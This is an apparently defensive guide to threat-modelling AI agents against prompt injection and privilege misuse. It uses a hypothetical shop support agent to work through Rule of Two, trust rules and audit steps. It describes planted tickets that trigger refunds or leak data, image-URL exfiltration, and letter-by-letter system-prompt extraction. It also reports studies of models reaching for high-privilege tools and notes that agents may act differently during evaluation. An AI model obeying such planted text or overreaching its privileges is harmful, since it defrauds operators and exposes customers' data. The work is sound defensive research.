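Models do not reliably keep to low-privilege tools, even when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. The low-privilege tools failed at first with temporary faults such as connection errors. In more than 30% of tasks, six of the models each used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one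 in another 35 after trying two low-privilege ones. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools had started failing.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced these choices, and that adding an instruction to the labels did so more consistently. Three of the models that Yang and colleagues tested also stayed below 10%. Better models and prompts therefore help, but the prompt doesn't have to prevent actions that the agent's account cannot perform.

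Guidance that SANS and AWS published in September 2026 places enforcement outside the model, on the principle that "The model is never the control". According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS wrote it with three AWS specialists for companies that already have agents running or in development.

Under the guidance, a query should return only the records that the user may see, and the system should filter the results before they enter the context window. The guidance also recommends default deny for tool calls, which it describes as the most critical pattern for securing agents. A policy engine, a program separate from the model, checks each call and refuses it unless a rule explicitly allows it. The guidance names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as suitable engines.

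For a refund, the model requests `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The harness passes the request to the policy engine, along with the staff member's name and the open ticket. The engine looks for a rule that lets this person refund this amount on this order. If there is none, the payment provider never receives the request. The engine has to check the details of each call, because permission to use the tool would otherwise cover any amount. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a gateway that can check these details.

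AWS sells that gateway, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but Saltzer and Schroeder recommended default deny in 1975, under the name "fail-safe defaults". A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to make the system refuse a legitimate request, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets through something that should have been blocked, perhaps unnoticed.

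A policy engine can check only what its rules cover. It can refuse a $500 refund but cannot verify whether a parcel was late. It can also confirm that a reply is going to the ticket's author without detecting that the text contains somebody else's address. Under the SANS and AWS guidance, high-impact actions go to a person regardless of the system's confidence level.

### Safe tools in unsafe combinations

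`post_reply` can send out whatever `read_customer` has put in the context window, so together they can leak an address even though each is safe alone. Other combinations can be just as dangerous, and there are many to check.

tianpan.co's *Tool-Composition Privilege Escalation*, a blog post, estimates that an agent with 15 tools has roughly 200 possible two-step sequences. The support agent's five tools already give 20 ordered pairs, before counting longer sequences. Fortunately, a reviewer can use the matrix to find the dangerous ones. She can look for one tool that reaches private data and another that lets data leave. She can also look for a tool that writes to memory alongside one whose effects nobody can undo, since a note saved today could cause a refund next week. OpenAI's guide adds the combination of a command line and unrestricted network access, which can bypass the limits on other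 tools.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced this kind of search to a simple rule that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The privilege matrix shows access to private data and external communication in its columns for data reached and data leaving. Untrusted content can be harder to find there. A ticket enters the context window without a tool call, so the reviewer also has to check the input surfaces on the diagram.

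Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's rule and a similar one for the Chromium browser. It labels three properties:

- **A**: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session (the period in which it keeps one context window). If it needs all three, it should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's external communication because it includes changes such as refunds. Property B is also broader than Willison's equivalent, since a payment system counts even if the agent reads nothing private from it.

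Both rules flag the full support agent. They differ on smaller versions of it:

| Tools in this version | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What a stranger's ticket could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Flagged | Flagged | Leaked addresses and undeserved refunds |
| `search_articles`, `issue_refund` | Not flagged | Flagged | Undeserved refunds |
| `search_articles`, `post_reply` | Not flagged | Not flagged | A false promise in the shop's name |
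| `search_articles`, `read_customer` | Not flagged | Not flagged | A misleading summary for staff |

The trifecta does not cover the undeserved refund because it deals only with data theft. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover excessive privileges in general or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation.

The last version may also be less safe than it looks. Willison warns that a tool can leak data by loading an image or providing a link, because the web address can contain stolen information. If the staff chat automatically displays images from addresses that the model writes, the agent can communicate externally without `post_reply`, and both rules should flag it.

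Memory exposes another weakness in the Rule of Two, which counts properties within one session. If an agent without property B in one session saves a note containing words from a stranger's ticket, the note carries those words into later sessions. One of those sessions might receive no tickets and so appear to have only properties B and C. Meta suggests filtering data by author in agents of this kind, but the filter would catch the note only if the memory store had recorded the original author.

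### Do useful agents need all three properties?

McKerchar raises a practical objection to both rules. People want agents that can read their data, understand outside material and take action. He calls the resulting danger "the architectural cost of usefulness", and says that pilot projects fail when restrictions make the agent ineffective. The support agent needs all three abilities to answer a question about a late parcel, because it has to look up the order, read the ticket and send a reply.

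One response, which AWS recommends, is to divide the work so that no single component has all three properties. The shop could use one component to read the ticket and pass on only an order number and a category from a fixed list. A second component could then handle the customer's record without seeing the ticket. This would work for routine questions, but not for an unusual complaint whose details matter, because if the first component passed on the customer's own words, it could also pass on a planted instruction.

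Another response is to keep all the tools but limit what they can do. `read_customer` could return only the record that the staff member has selected, and `post_reply` could send only to that customer's registered email address, without publishing anything on the ticket. A planted instruction could then make the agent send a customer her own data, but not somebody else's. Meta accepts this kind of change because it does not count sending to trusted recipients as property C. This makes the objection weaker than it first appears, but McKerchar notes that an agent can't improvise with sealed tools and that somebody has to maintain any list of permitted destinations.

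The shop could also require human approval, which Meta recommends when an agent needs all three properties. AWS warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. Meta concedes that approval works poorly for background processes, because there may be nobody to ask. McKerchar's compromise is to approve safe, frequent actions automatically and have people decide on rare, irreversible ones.

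The shop might let the agent refund up to $30 on the order the staff member selected, and require her approval for anything larger. Someone could still get a small refund by submitting a dishonest ticket, but the shop may decide that these refunds cost less than checking every request.

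## Who can write to each input, and what the agent can then do

The data-flow diagram shows where text enters the support agent, and the privilege matrix shows what its tools can do. A triple of writer, action and privilege level connects the two. It counts as a finding when the action's privilege level is higher than the writer has without the agent.

Suppose a manager who may grant refunds asks the agent for one. There is no finding, because she could have issued the refund herself. If a stranger's ticket leads the agent to refund the same amount with the same tool and login, that is a finding, because the person who wrote the ticket could not have issued the refund.

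Let *R*(*w*) be the set of operations that writer *w* can perform alone, and let *E*(*a*) be the set of operations that action *a* involves. The triple is a finding if *E*(*a*) contains any operation outside *R*(*w*). For example, a reply that tells a customer about her own order is harmless, but it becomes a finding if it also includes her neighbour's address.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison in its formal definition of a confused deputy, but only for the logged-in user who gives the command. The triple extends it to everyone whose text reaches the model, including people who don't know the agent exists.

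### The same question in other forms

The triple condenses a question that practitioners have published in several forms. A security guide from AI Engineer lists three questions for every value that crosses a trust boundary: who created it or can modify it, which identity it represents, and which data, tools and effects it makes reachable. 0DIN, which collects reports of vulnerabilities in AI systems, looks for much the same facts in them: the input that triggered the action, the command or workflow that ran, and the permission boundary that failed.

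tianpan.co's *Prompt Injection Surface Area Mapping* scores each input surface on five factors. Two of them, the origin of the content and what the agent can do after receiving it, match the triple. The other three are whether the content arrives without any action by the user, whether it passes on to other agents, and whether the agent could do something irreversible. They help a team decide which findings to fix first, since the triple's own test gives only a yes or a no.

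The security firm NCC Group uses a table. Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, calls it a source-sink matrix. A source is a system that produces input for the model, and a sink is a component that uses the model's output. The aim is to find attackers who can put data into a source they control and have it reach a sink they want to influence. His example has four sources and three sinks:

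| Sink | User profile | Account descriptions | Document database | User's context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the user | Not applicable | Conversation poisoning | Conversation poisoning | Not applicable |
| Formatted text in the interface | Not applicable | Conversation exfiltration | Conversation exfiltration | Not applicable |
| Component that writes internal settings | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | Not applicable | Excessive agency |

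In conversation poisoning, someone else's text distorts the answers a user receives. In conversation exfiltration, that text causes the user's conversation to leak, for instance through an image URL. Excessive agency means the model can take actions that the text's author is not allowed to take.

The user profile column shows that the danger of a source depends on what the model's output can affect. A user who plants instructions in her own profile can distort only her own answers, which is presumably why Brauchler marks that cell as not applicable. The same profile becomes a threat when the model's output can change the application's internal settings, because users are not allowed to change those.

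Sinks also include more than tools. In the shop, the window where staff read the agent's answers is a sink, although it has no row in the privilege matrix. The sources in the table are systems, not people, so a team still has to work out who can write to a source such as "account descriptions".

The talk also includes an exercise called "models as threat actors", which Brauchler had introduced in his 2024 article. The team imagines that an attacker has replaced every model in the system, and works out what the attacker could do. For a more precise result, the team imagines the replacement only where a model receives untrusted data. In the support agent, an attacker in the model's place could read customers' records one after another and request a refund on every order. The exercise is quick because nobody has to guess which planted instructions would work.

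Threat modelling is useful even where no outsider can reach the model. In an example from Brauchler's article, a factory uses a model to stop production when it detects a danger to life. A hostile or faulty model could leave the machines running or keep stopping them for no reason. Brauchler suggests adding ordinary checks alongside the model for conditions that engineers already know to be dangerous, with a failsafe that halts production if the model misjudges them.

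The exercise shows the worst outcome but not who could cause it. In its simplest form, it lists the same disasters for an agent that reads strangers' tickets as for one that reads only a manager's requests, whereas triples distinguish the two cases.

### Indirect writers

A person can write to an input surface without access to it if some component copies their text there. To account for these indirect writers, the reviewer applies one rule to every pair of surfaces: if content of surface *s* can be copied to surface *t*, every writer of *s* is also a writer of *t*. The reviewer repeats this until a round adds no new writers. The process always ends, because each round can only add writers and the number of writers and surfaces is finite.

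In the support agent, `save_memory` copies text from the context window to the memory store. The window can contain text from any of the six surfaces, so anyone who can write to one of them can also get text into memory. `post_reply` also copies text, by publishing an answer on the ticket. If the harness later loads the ticket with its earlier replies, that answer returns to the context window as ticket text.

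| Input surface | Direct writers | Indirect writers |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers | None |
| Staff chat | Staff | None |
| Ticket text | Anyone on the internet | Everyone whose text the agent has read, through `post_reply` |
| Customer records | Customers, the order system | None |
| Help articles | Editors | None |
| Memory | None | Everyone whose text the agent has read, through `save_memory` |

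One round is enough here, but a second would be needed if the shop ran a nightly program that turned popular memory notes into help articles. The first round would add the ticket's author to the list of people who can write to memory. The second would add everyone on that list to the writers of help articles, which only editors were supposed to control. A reviewer who stopped after the first round would miss that a stranger could now influence the help articles.

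A summary should be treated as a copy of what the agent read, because nobody outside the model can tell which texts influenced what it wrote. A note that small refunds need no checking might not share a single phrase with the ticket that prompted it. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, calls tracking individual values through a language model an open problem. The monitor therefore gives any location the agent writes to the combined labels of everything the agent had read before. This overstates the danger, since a harmless note about opening hours counts as the stranger's work if a ticket was in the context window at the time. The alternative is to guess which notes are harmless, and an attacker would try to make a planted note look harmless.

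People also copy text. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, acknowledges that what a system displays can steer what the user types next, which the system then accepts as trusted input. If a staff member pastes a paragraph from a ticket into the chat, the ticket's author has written to the staff chat. The table assumes that staff use their own words. A cautious team would either add the public to the staff chat row or have the chat window label pasted text as coming from outside.

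If a component passes on only a number or a choice from a fixed list, the person who supplies its input does not become a writer to the next component. They can influence the value but cannot send text of their own through it.

### The least trusted input

The trust boundary between the support agent's model and its tools rests on a rule that Brauchler's talk states for any context window: trust it exactly as far as the least trusted input in it. If *t*(*x*) is the trust level of a text *x*, the trust level of a context window *C* is

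*t*(*C*) = min { *t*(*x*) : *x* in *C* }.

The model takes on this level each time the harness sends it a prompt, so the support agent drops to the level of an anonymous member of the public as soon as the harness loads a ticket.

Brauchler illustrates the rule with an application that can buy products, delete accounts, add friends and report the weather. When a user asks about the weather, the weather service answers that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. The weather service should not have access to the user's money, but the model that reads its answer can spend it. A second model that checks the first one's output for attacks also becomes untrusted, because it reads the attacker's text too.

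Kenneth Biba described a rule like this in 1977, as one of several policies for protecting the integrity of data, which means preventing improper changes to it. In his low-water-mark policy, every program and every file has an integrity level. A program that reads a lower-level file drops to that file's level, and from then on it may change only files at or below its new level. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this policy to agents. Reading untrusted data lowers an agent's integrity, and the agent may then not authorise high-integrity actions. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the policy to memory, so that a note has the lowest authority of any text that went into it.

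Biba's levels are easiest to use when they form a single scale, but people's rights often don't form one. A customer may see her own orders and an editor may change help articles, but neither has all the other's rights, so neither is simply less trusted. The support agent's reviewer can use sets of rights instead. An action is safe for a given context window if every writer with content in it could have performed the action alone, that is, if *E*(*a*) lies inside the intersection of their sets *R*(*w*). This is the same as applying the test for triples to each of those writers and getting no findings.

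Under the low-water-mark policy, trust levels only fall, so one ticket lowers the trust of everything that follows in the same conversation. Memory can make the drop permanent. The first note that the model saves while a ticket is in the context window gets the public's trust level, and the harness loads that note into every later conversation. Every later conversation then starts at that level, so under a strict reading of the rule, the agent could never issue another refund.

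The shop could prevent this by keeping tickets from influencing memory, or it could let someone restore trust in a note after checking it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) takes the second approach and requires at least two independent parties to corroborate an entry before its authority can rise. For a small shop, preventing the notes is probably easier than finding two people to check each one.

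### The Trust-Authorization Matrix

In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace many failures to a mismatch between how far a system trusts information and what it authorises based on it. The horizontal axis of their Trust-Authorization Matrix divides actions into low and high risk according to their consequences. Deleting files and sending data out of the system, for example, are high risk. The vertical axis divides the information behind an action into low and high trust.

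Trust in the matrix depends on the strength of the evidence for a belief, scored as *τ* between 0 and 1, and on how well the system has checked the source, recorded as *π*. Trust is high only if *τ* reaches a chosen threshold and the source is verified or attested. A well-supported claim from an unknown website therefore has low trust, as does a poorly supported claim from a verified colleague.

The failure state is an agent taking a high-risk action based on low-trust information. The system refuses such actions, as well as any high-risk action that has no verifiable justification. It sends high-risk actions based on high-trust information to a person for approval. Low-trust information may still lead to low-risk actions.

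Shi and colleagues apply these rules to an attack on agents connected to GitHub through its official MCP server. An attacker planted instructions in a public issue, and an agent that read the issue then published the contents of a private file in a public comment. The agent's account could read private files and post comments, so an ordinary permission check allowed both steps. Under the matrix, posting the comment is a high-risk action and the issue is a low-trust source, so the system refuses to post.

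They also prove that no high-risk action can follow from low-trust information, provided that the agent lists every belief behind each plan. That condition is hard to meet because the system can reject a plan without a list but may not recognise an incomplete one. A model misled by a ticket might cite only the staff member's request. Siu and colleagues describe finding out which inputs caused an action as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Until someone solves it, a cautious system has to assume that the model used everything in its context window. The matrix then treats the window much as Brauchler's rule does. Shi and colleagues present their model as a way to organise existing research and acknowledge that it depends on strong assumptions.

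The matrix and the triple can give different results because the matrix compares trust with consequences, while the triple compares one party's rights with another's. A trainee who asks the support agent for a refund is a verified source requesting a high-risk action, so the matrix sends her request to a person, although the triple already shows that she has no right to issue refunds. A team might also classify reading one customer's order date as low risk, and the matrix would then allow it after any ticket, but under the triple it is still a finding if a stranger's text caused the agent to read the date.

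### Thirty cells for the support agent

The support agent has six input surfaces and five tools, which gives a grid of 30 cells. Each cell represents the possibility that text from one surface leads to a call to one tool. The reviewer then replaces each surface with the people who can write to it, which turns each cell into one or more triples.

Outsiders write directly to the ticket text and to the customer records, where customers edit their names, addresses and delivery notes. Pairing each of these two inputs with each of the five tools gives 10 cells. Outsiders can also write to memory indirectly, when their text is copied there through `save_memory`. That adds 5 cells, for a total of 15, or half the grid. The nightly program that turns notes into articles would raise the total to 20.

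A reviewer who considered only direct writers would count only 10 cells and miss others, including the one where memory leads to a refund.

Not all 15 cells produce a finding. Three involve `search_articles`, and outsiders can already read the help articles if they are on the shop's public website. The other 15 cells can also be unsafe. The trainee's refund, for example, belongs to the staff chat row. An editor, or somebody who has stolen an editor's password, could also plant an instruction in a help article and obtain a refund that editors cannot issue. It makes sense to start with outsiders because there are far more of them and the shop has little control over them.

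### Closing eleven cells

Suppose the shop makes two changes. First, it passes the model only typed, non-text fields from a customer's record: an order number, a date, an amount, and a delivery status from a fixed list. Names, addresses and delivery notes stay outside the context window. If a reply needs the customer's name, the model can write a placeholder for the harness to fill in, using only the recipient's details.

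Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* illustrates this with a model that reads product descriptions and suggests how many items to buy. If the model passes on only a whole number, the worst a malicious description can cause is a bad suggestion about quantity. Ordinary code has to enforce the type, because a planted instruction could cause a model to let text through. In the shop, a customer can still influence the number of items in an order, but she can't use that number to tell the model anything else, which closes the five cells for customer records.

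Second, the harness switches off `save_memory` while a ticket is in the context window. This closes the cell where a ticket leads to a saved note. Outsiders then no longer have a route into memory, so the five cells for memory close as well.

The second change works only if a summary of the ticket is treated as the ticket itself. Otherwise, the model could save a note from the summary after the original text has left the context window. The harness therefore needs to start a fresh context window before it switches the tool back on. Staff also have to check or delete any notes the agent saved before the change, since those may already contain outsiders' instructions.

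Of the 15 cells, 4 remain. All of them start from the ticket text:

| Tool | What the ticket's author still gains | Finding? |
|---|---|---|
| `search_articles` | Control over a search of articles that anyone can read | No |
| `read_customer` | Other customers' order numbers, dates, amounts and delivery statuses in the context window, though the author sees them only if a reply includes them | Yes |
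| `post_reply` | An answer in the shop's name with wording the author chose, which may include order details or internal notes from the context window | Yes |
| `issue_refund` | A refund on any order, which only authorised staff should be able to grant | Yes |

The number of cells has fallen by almost three-quarters, but the danger has not fallen as much. A stranger can still obtain somebody else's order details and cause a refund. But addresses no longer reach the model, and an attack now ends with the conversation in which it began. The count is useful for checking that a review has covered everything and for comparing two designs of the same agent, but it is a poor guide to how serious the remaining cells are.

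Limiting `read_customer` to the requester's record would not ensure that a ticket leads only to the record of the person who wrote it. The shop's web form requires no login, so the shop doesn't know who that person is. Without planting any instruction, a stranger can enter Maria's name and order number with his own email address and ask when "my order" will arrive. The harness treats Maria as the requester and allows the tool to return her record. `post_reply` then sends the details to the stranger, even though every component has followed the rule.

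Checking that the email address matches Maria's record would not solve the problem, because the stranger could enter her address. The email would then go to her, but `post_reply` also publishes the answer on the ticket, where he may be able to read it.

The limit works only if the shop first verifies the writer, for example by requiring a login or sending a confirmation link to the registered address. Siu and colleagues class logged-out users, like web pages and external files, as unauthenticated sources. For an unauthenticated writer, *R*(*w*) contains only what any member of the public can do, whatever name is on the ticket. Once Maria has logged in, *R*(*w*) includes her own record, which she could open on her account page anyway, so the finding no longer applies.

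The customer number also has to come from the login, never from the ticket. Otherwise Maria could log in as herself and write a ticket that persuades the model to request another customer's record. In the talk, Brauchler calls this protection trust binding. The program attaches the user's authorisation to each tool call through a mechanism that never appears in the context window.

### Is the trust rule too strict?

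Siu and colleagues argue that restrictions which ignore context make agents less useful. The same sentence can be an attack in one situation and a legitimate instruction in another. An agent helping a user cook should follow an online recipe's instruction to bake something at 350°F, but not a planted instruction on the same page to email all the user's data to an attacker. Both instructions come from an unverified website, so a defence that blocks or allows everything from outside would mishandle one of them.

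They support the argument with results from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. A detector that looks for planted instructions reduced successful attacks by 86%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. This large drop came from the detector mistaking harmless text for attacks. The trust rule lets the agent read anything, without judging the text, and limits what the agent can do afterwards. The result therefore shows that crude blocking prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks, but it doesn't show how many the trust rule would prevent.

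The agent can read out the recipe's oven temperature without breaking the rule, because doing so uses no privilege that the website's owner lacks. Ordering the ingredients conflicts with the rule, because the agent spends the user's money after reading a stranger's page. A strict application of the rule would stop the order, and most users would find that annoying.

Siu and colleagues would instead allow an action that an outside source prompted if the action serves the user's goal. One condition in their combined formula requires the action to serve the goal. Another requires each instruction behind the action to come from an authenticated source, unless the action serves the goal. Any action that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the check on sources can never block anything by itself. Yet Siu and colleagues call it a violation when a recipe page tells the agent which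 of the user's payment methods to use, even though paying for the ingredients serves the user's goal. Their condition on sources should block this but would let it through.

The support agent has the same difficulty. A staff member asks it to deal with a ticket whose author claims that a parcel never arrived and demands a refund. Issuing the refund serves the staff member's goal, but a judge who knew that goal perfectly would still need to know whether the claim was true and whether the ticket's author was entitled to the money.

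Nobody can yet make this judgement reliably. Siu and colleagues define it through "oracle functions", ideal procedures that identify the instructions behind an action, trace their sources and decide whether the action serves the goal. They say that building working versions remains an open problem, and that a language model acting as judge may be inconsistent when an attacker is trying to mislead it. The trust rule is cruder, but a program can apply it by checking which surfaces have contributed to the context window.

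Designers can also make the rule less restrictive by keeping untrusted text away from the model that holds the privileges. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a second agent reads the outside material and returns a labelled result that the main agent can pass on without reading it, so the main agent's trust level does not drop. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer by viewing its screen, where a website's own buttons appear beside strangers' comments. Treating the whole screen as untrusted would make the agent useless, so the system shows the agent only the parts it can identify as the website operator's own. Hiding too much may leave the agent unable to read a button, but it does not make the agent easier to attack.

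Neither approach helps when the free text of an unusual complaint has to influence a refund. The trust rule can determine which actions need further authorisation, and a staff member can judge the context. When she presses the approval button, her approval goes directly to the harness without passing through the context window, so the ticket's author can try to persuade her but cannot issue the approval.

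## How audits are run, and what practitioners say they do

An auditor begins by listing the agent's parts and ends by checking that the repairs work. The auditor may be an outside consultant or a member of the company's own security team. The ten steps below show the order in which to use the diagram, the privilege matrix and the triples. They draw on the published methods of the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits.

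| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | Auditor and the manager responsible for the agent | A list of components and of anything the audit leaves out |
| Documents | Developers supply them | System prompt, tool definitions, descriptions of connected systems |
| Interviews | Auditor, with developers and the staff who use the agent | Assumptions that nobody had written down |
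| Data-flow diagram | Auditor draws it, developers correct it | Input surfaces, flows and trust boundaries |
| Privilege matrix | Auditor, with whoever administers the accounts | The effective permissions behind each tool |
| Triples | Auditor | Writers matched with actions they could not perform alone |
| Ranking | Auditor and manager | An order in which to test and repair |
| Live tests | Testers, on a copy of the system | A record of every attempt and its result |
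| Report | Auditor | Findings with proposed repairs |
| Retest | Auditor or a second tester | A decision on whether each finding is closed |

### Scope, documents and interviews

An audit can fail at the first step if the team treats the model and its chat window as the whole system. For the shop's support agent, that would leave out the public web form. A playbook for MAESTRO, the seven-layer framework, guards against this by having teams list every component before they analyse threats.

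Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with what needs protection. Teams remember databases and passwords but often neglect less tangible assets, such as users' trust in the answers. Microsoft also suggests deciding early which actions the system should never take. A shop, for example, might decide that its agent must never send one customer's address to another, and testers can later try to make it do so.

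According to Brauchler, the most important document for testers is a description of the architecture, including the upstream systems that feed the model and the downstream systems that use its output. Testers also need the system prompt, the expected data formats, the structure of the model's input and the settings that control randomness.

These documents may describe the system as planned rather than as built. Microsoft warns against relying on simplified design documents and tells teams to find out how the program actually assembles prompts, memory and other context. One way is to ask for a log of a complete context window from an ordinary working day. For the support agent, the log might show that the harness loads a ticket's earlier replies along with the ticket, even if no design document mentions this.

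Auditors interview people to bring out their assumptions about the system. Trail of Bits (2025) talks extensively with its clients as part of its threat-modelling process, TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). A developer at the shop might say that only staff can use the agent. Only staff can type in the chat window, but other people can write text that reaches the model. An auditor who interviews only developers will also miss habits the developers don't know about, such as staff pasting customers' messages into the chat.

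### Why NCC Group favours white-box reviews

Testers in a white-box review can see the system's design, prompts and settings, while those in a black-box test have only what an outsider would have. Brauchler considers black-box tests of AI systems possible but recommends white-box reviews, with open discussion between testers and developers. The model's answers vary and arrive slowly, and somebody has to read large amounts of generated text to see whether an attack worked. Testing tools were also immature when he wrote in 2024. Information from the developers therefore saves more time than in an ordinary test, or lets the testers cover more of the system for the same money.

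One of his examples shows how much having the system prompt can help a tester. An application asks a model whether a joke is funny and shows the user only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a joke with an added instruction to answer "funny" if the model's first instruction begins with a letter from A to M. Repeating such questions can reveal the system prompt one letter at a time. But models make things up, so a black-box tester has to ask each question several times and may still not know whether the recovered text is correct. A tester who has the system prompt can check the recovered text against it.

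Auditors have little reason to attempt some attacks, such as adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a model perform a different computing task from the one its owner intended. Brauchler notes that this is difficult outside academic settings and that assessing the risk by interviewing the system's architect takes less effort.

White-box access partly makes up for a tester's shorter schedule. A real attacker doesn't have the documents but may have much more time. Many models are free to download, and Brauchler points out that someone who obtains or guesses the settings can build a private copy of the system and practise on it without alerting anyone. He argues from reasoning and professional experience, and gives no figures comparing what reviews find with and without white-box access.

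### From the diagram to a ranked list

People sometimes mistake the diagram for the whole threat model, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. An audit that stops at the diagram describes the system but doesn't cover what can go wrong.

Trail of Bits places a trust boundary wherever a security control governs, or should govern, a connection. Marking where controls should exist is useful for agents because it makes missing ones visible. The support agent's harness passes every refund request to the payment provider without checking it, but the auditor still draws a boundary between them and records that nothing enforces it.

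A privilege matrix can be accurate when the auditor fills it in and still not show that the system checks permissions too rarely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and because the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only once, the attacker can reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The matrix should therefore record whether the system checks a permission at every call or only when the program starts.

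Another scenario from the agencies can be described by a single triple. A company gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The writer is the employee, the action is deleting the logs, and the privilege is the agent's write access, which the employee does not have.

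The nearest equivalent in TRAIL is the threat actor path, which pairs a connection with somebody who could misuse it. From these paths, the auditors write threat scenarios, each covering one connection across a trust boundary. A ticket that causes a refund crosses at least two boundaries, from the web form to the harness and from the harness to the payment provider, so the auditors must combine scenarios to show the full path. Trail of Bits does this in its comprehensive reviews. Its lightweight reviews include only a handful of scenarios with summary recommendations, and clients often use them to decide where to look further. A triple connects the ends of the path from the start but omits the route between them, which an engineer needs to fix the problem.

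For very large systems, Microsoft ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. People can handle rare, severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Microsoft rejects the traditional method of ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood because, in systems this large, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

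Ranking planted instructions by impact makes sense even for a shop that receives 100 tickets a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million accident with ordinary tickets would happen about once in 27 years, so the argument from scale does not apply. But an attacker chooses wording that makes failure likely and can send many copies.

Trail of Bits rates both severity and how difficult the attack is for different types of attacker. For an agent, difficulty is most useful as a measure of the access an attacker needs. An attacker can use the public form without an account but needs an editor's login to plant an instruction in a help article.

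### Why a failed attack does not clear a triple

Testers usually have time to try only the worst triples on a running system. It is safer to use a copy of the system with a fake payment provider, because a successful test with the real provider would send out money. Trail of Bits combined threat modelling with attempted attacks in its audit of Perplexity's Comet browser.

A common mistake is to mark a triple as safe after the model ignores a planted instruction a few times. The six agencies warn that an agent may act differently on identical prompts because of randomness in the model, differences in the context window or changes in its surroundings. If a ticket causes a refund in 5% of attempts, the chance of seeing no refund in 20 attempts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

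More generally, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that the tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, and 300 failures with one of up to about 1%. At 1%, an attacker who sends 100 tickets has a 63% chance of at least one success.

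Even those limits apply only to the text tested, on that version of the model and with similar material in the context window. The agencies note that small changes in wording can change test results, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Microsoft adds that models perform unevenly across languages, so a test in English is weak evidence of how an agent would handle the same ticket in another language.

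A tester can get firmer answers by dividing the triple into three parts:

- **Route.** The tester puts a harmless, unusual word in a ticket and searches the logged context windows for it. If the word appears, the writer can reach the model. If it doesn't, the tester still has to read the code for other routes.
- **Obedience.** The tester submits planted instructions many times and records how often the model follows them. The result is a rate for those instructions only.
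- **Enforcement.** The tester takes the model's place and sends the harness a request for a refund on an unrelated order. If the harness carries it out, nothing outside the model prevents the attack.

The enforcement test runs Brauchler's exercise, which treats the model as an attacker, on a live system. A refusal is good evidence that the triple is closed, provided the tester also tries other orders, amounts and users and reads the rules behind the refusal. If the model rarely obeys the attacker, that is a reason to fix other findings first, but not to remove this one from the list.

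### Writing a finding that an engineer can use

A useful audit finding specifies who can write to the input, how that input reaches the agent, which control is missing and what test the fix must pass. "The support agent is vulnerable to prompt injection" is true but too vague for an engineer to act on.

In its 2022 review of Linkerd, software that manages traffic between programs in a computing cluster, Trail of Bits reported that a web dashboard had no access controls. An attacker who found the dashboard's network address with a scanning tool could learn in detail what was running in the cluster and use that to choose targets. An engineer can see from this finding which component to change and what kind of control it lacks.

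A finding for the support agent could look like this, with invented test results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | A stranger's ticket can cause a refund on any order |
| Triple | Anyone with access to the web form; `issue_refund`; the shop's full refund rights with the payment provider |
| Route | Web form, ticket store, context window, model, harness, payment provider |
| Evidence | 3 of 60 planted tickets caused a refund in the test copy. The harness also carried out all 10 refund requests that the tester sent it directly |
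| Severity | High, because the shop may not get the money back |
| Difficulty | Low, because the attacker needs no account |
| Short-term repair | Require a staff member to approve every refund outside the context window |
| Long-term repair | Make the policy engine refuse a refund unless the staff member selected that order and may refund that amount |
| Retest | The harness refuses direct requests for any other order or for an amount above her limit |

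Trail of Bits gives a short-term and a long-term recommendation for each finding in its comprehensive reviews. Where possible, it recommends several overlapping fixes in case one fails. If the organization accepts a risk instead, it should record the reason so that later reviewers can check whether that reason still applies.

The retest in this example does not check whether the original ticket still works, because a developer could make that ticket fail by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and a different ticket would still succeed.

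### When to redo the model

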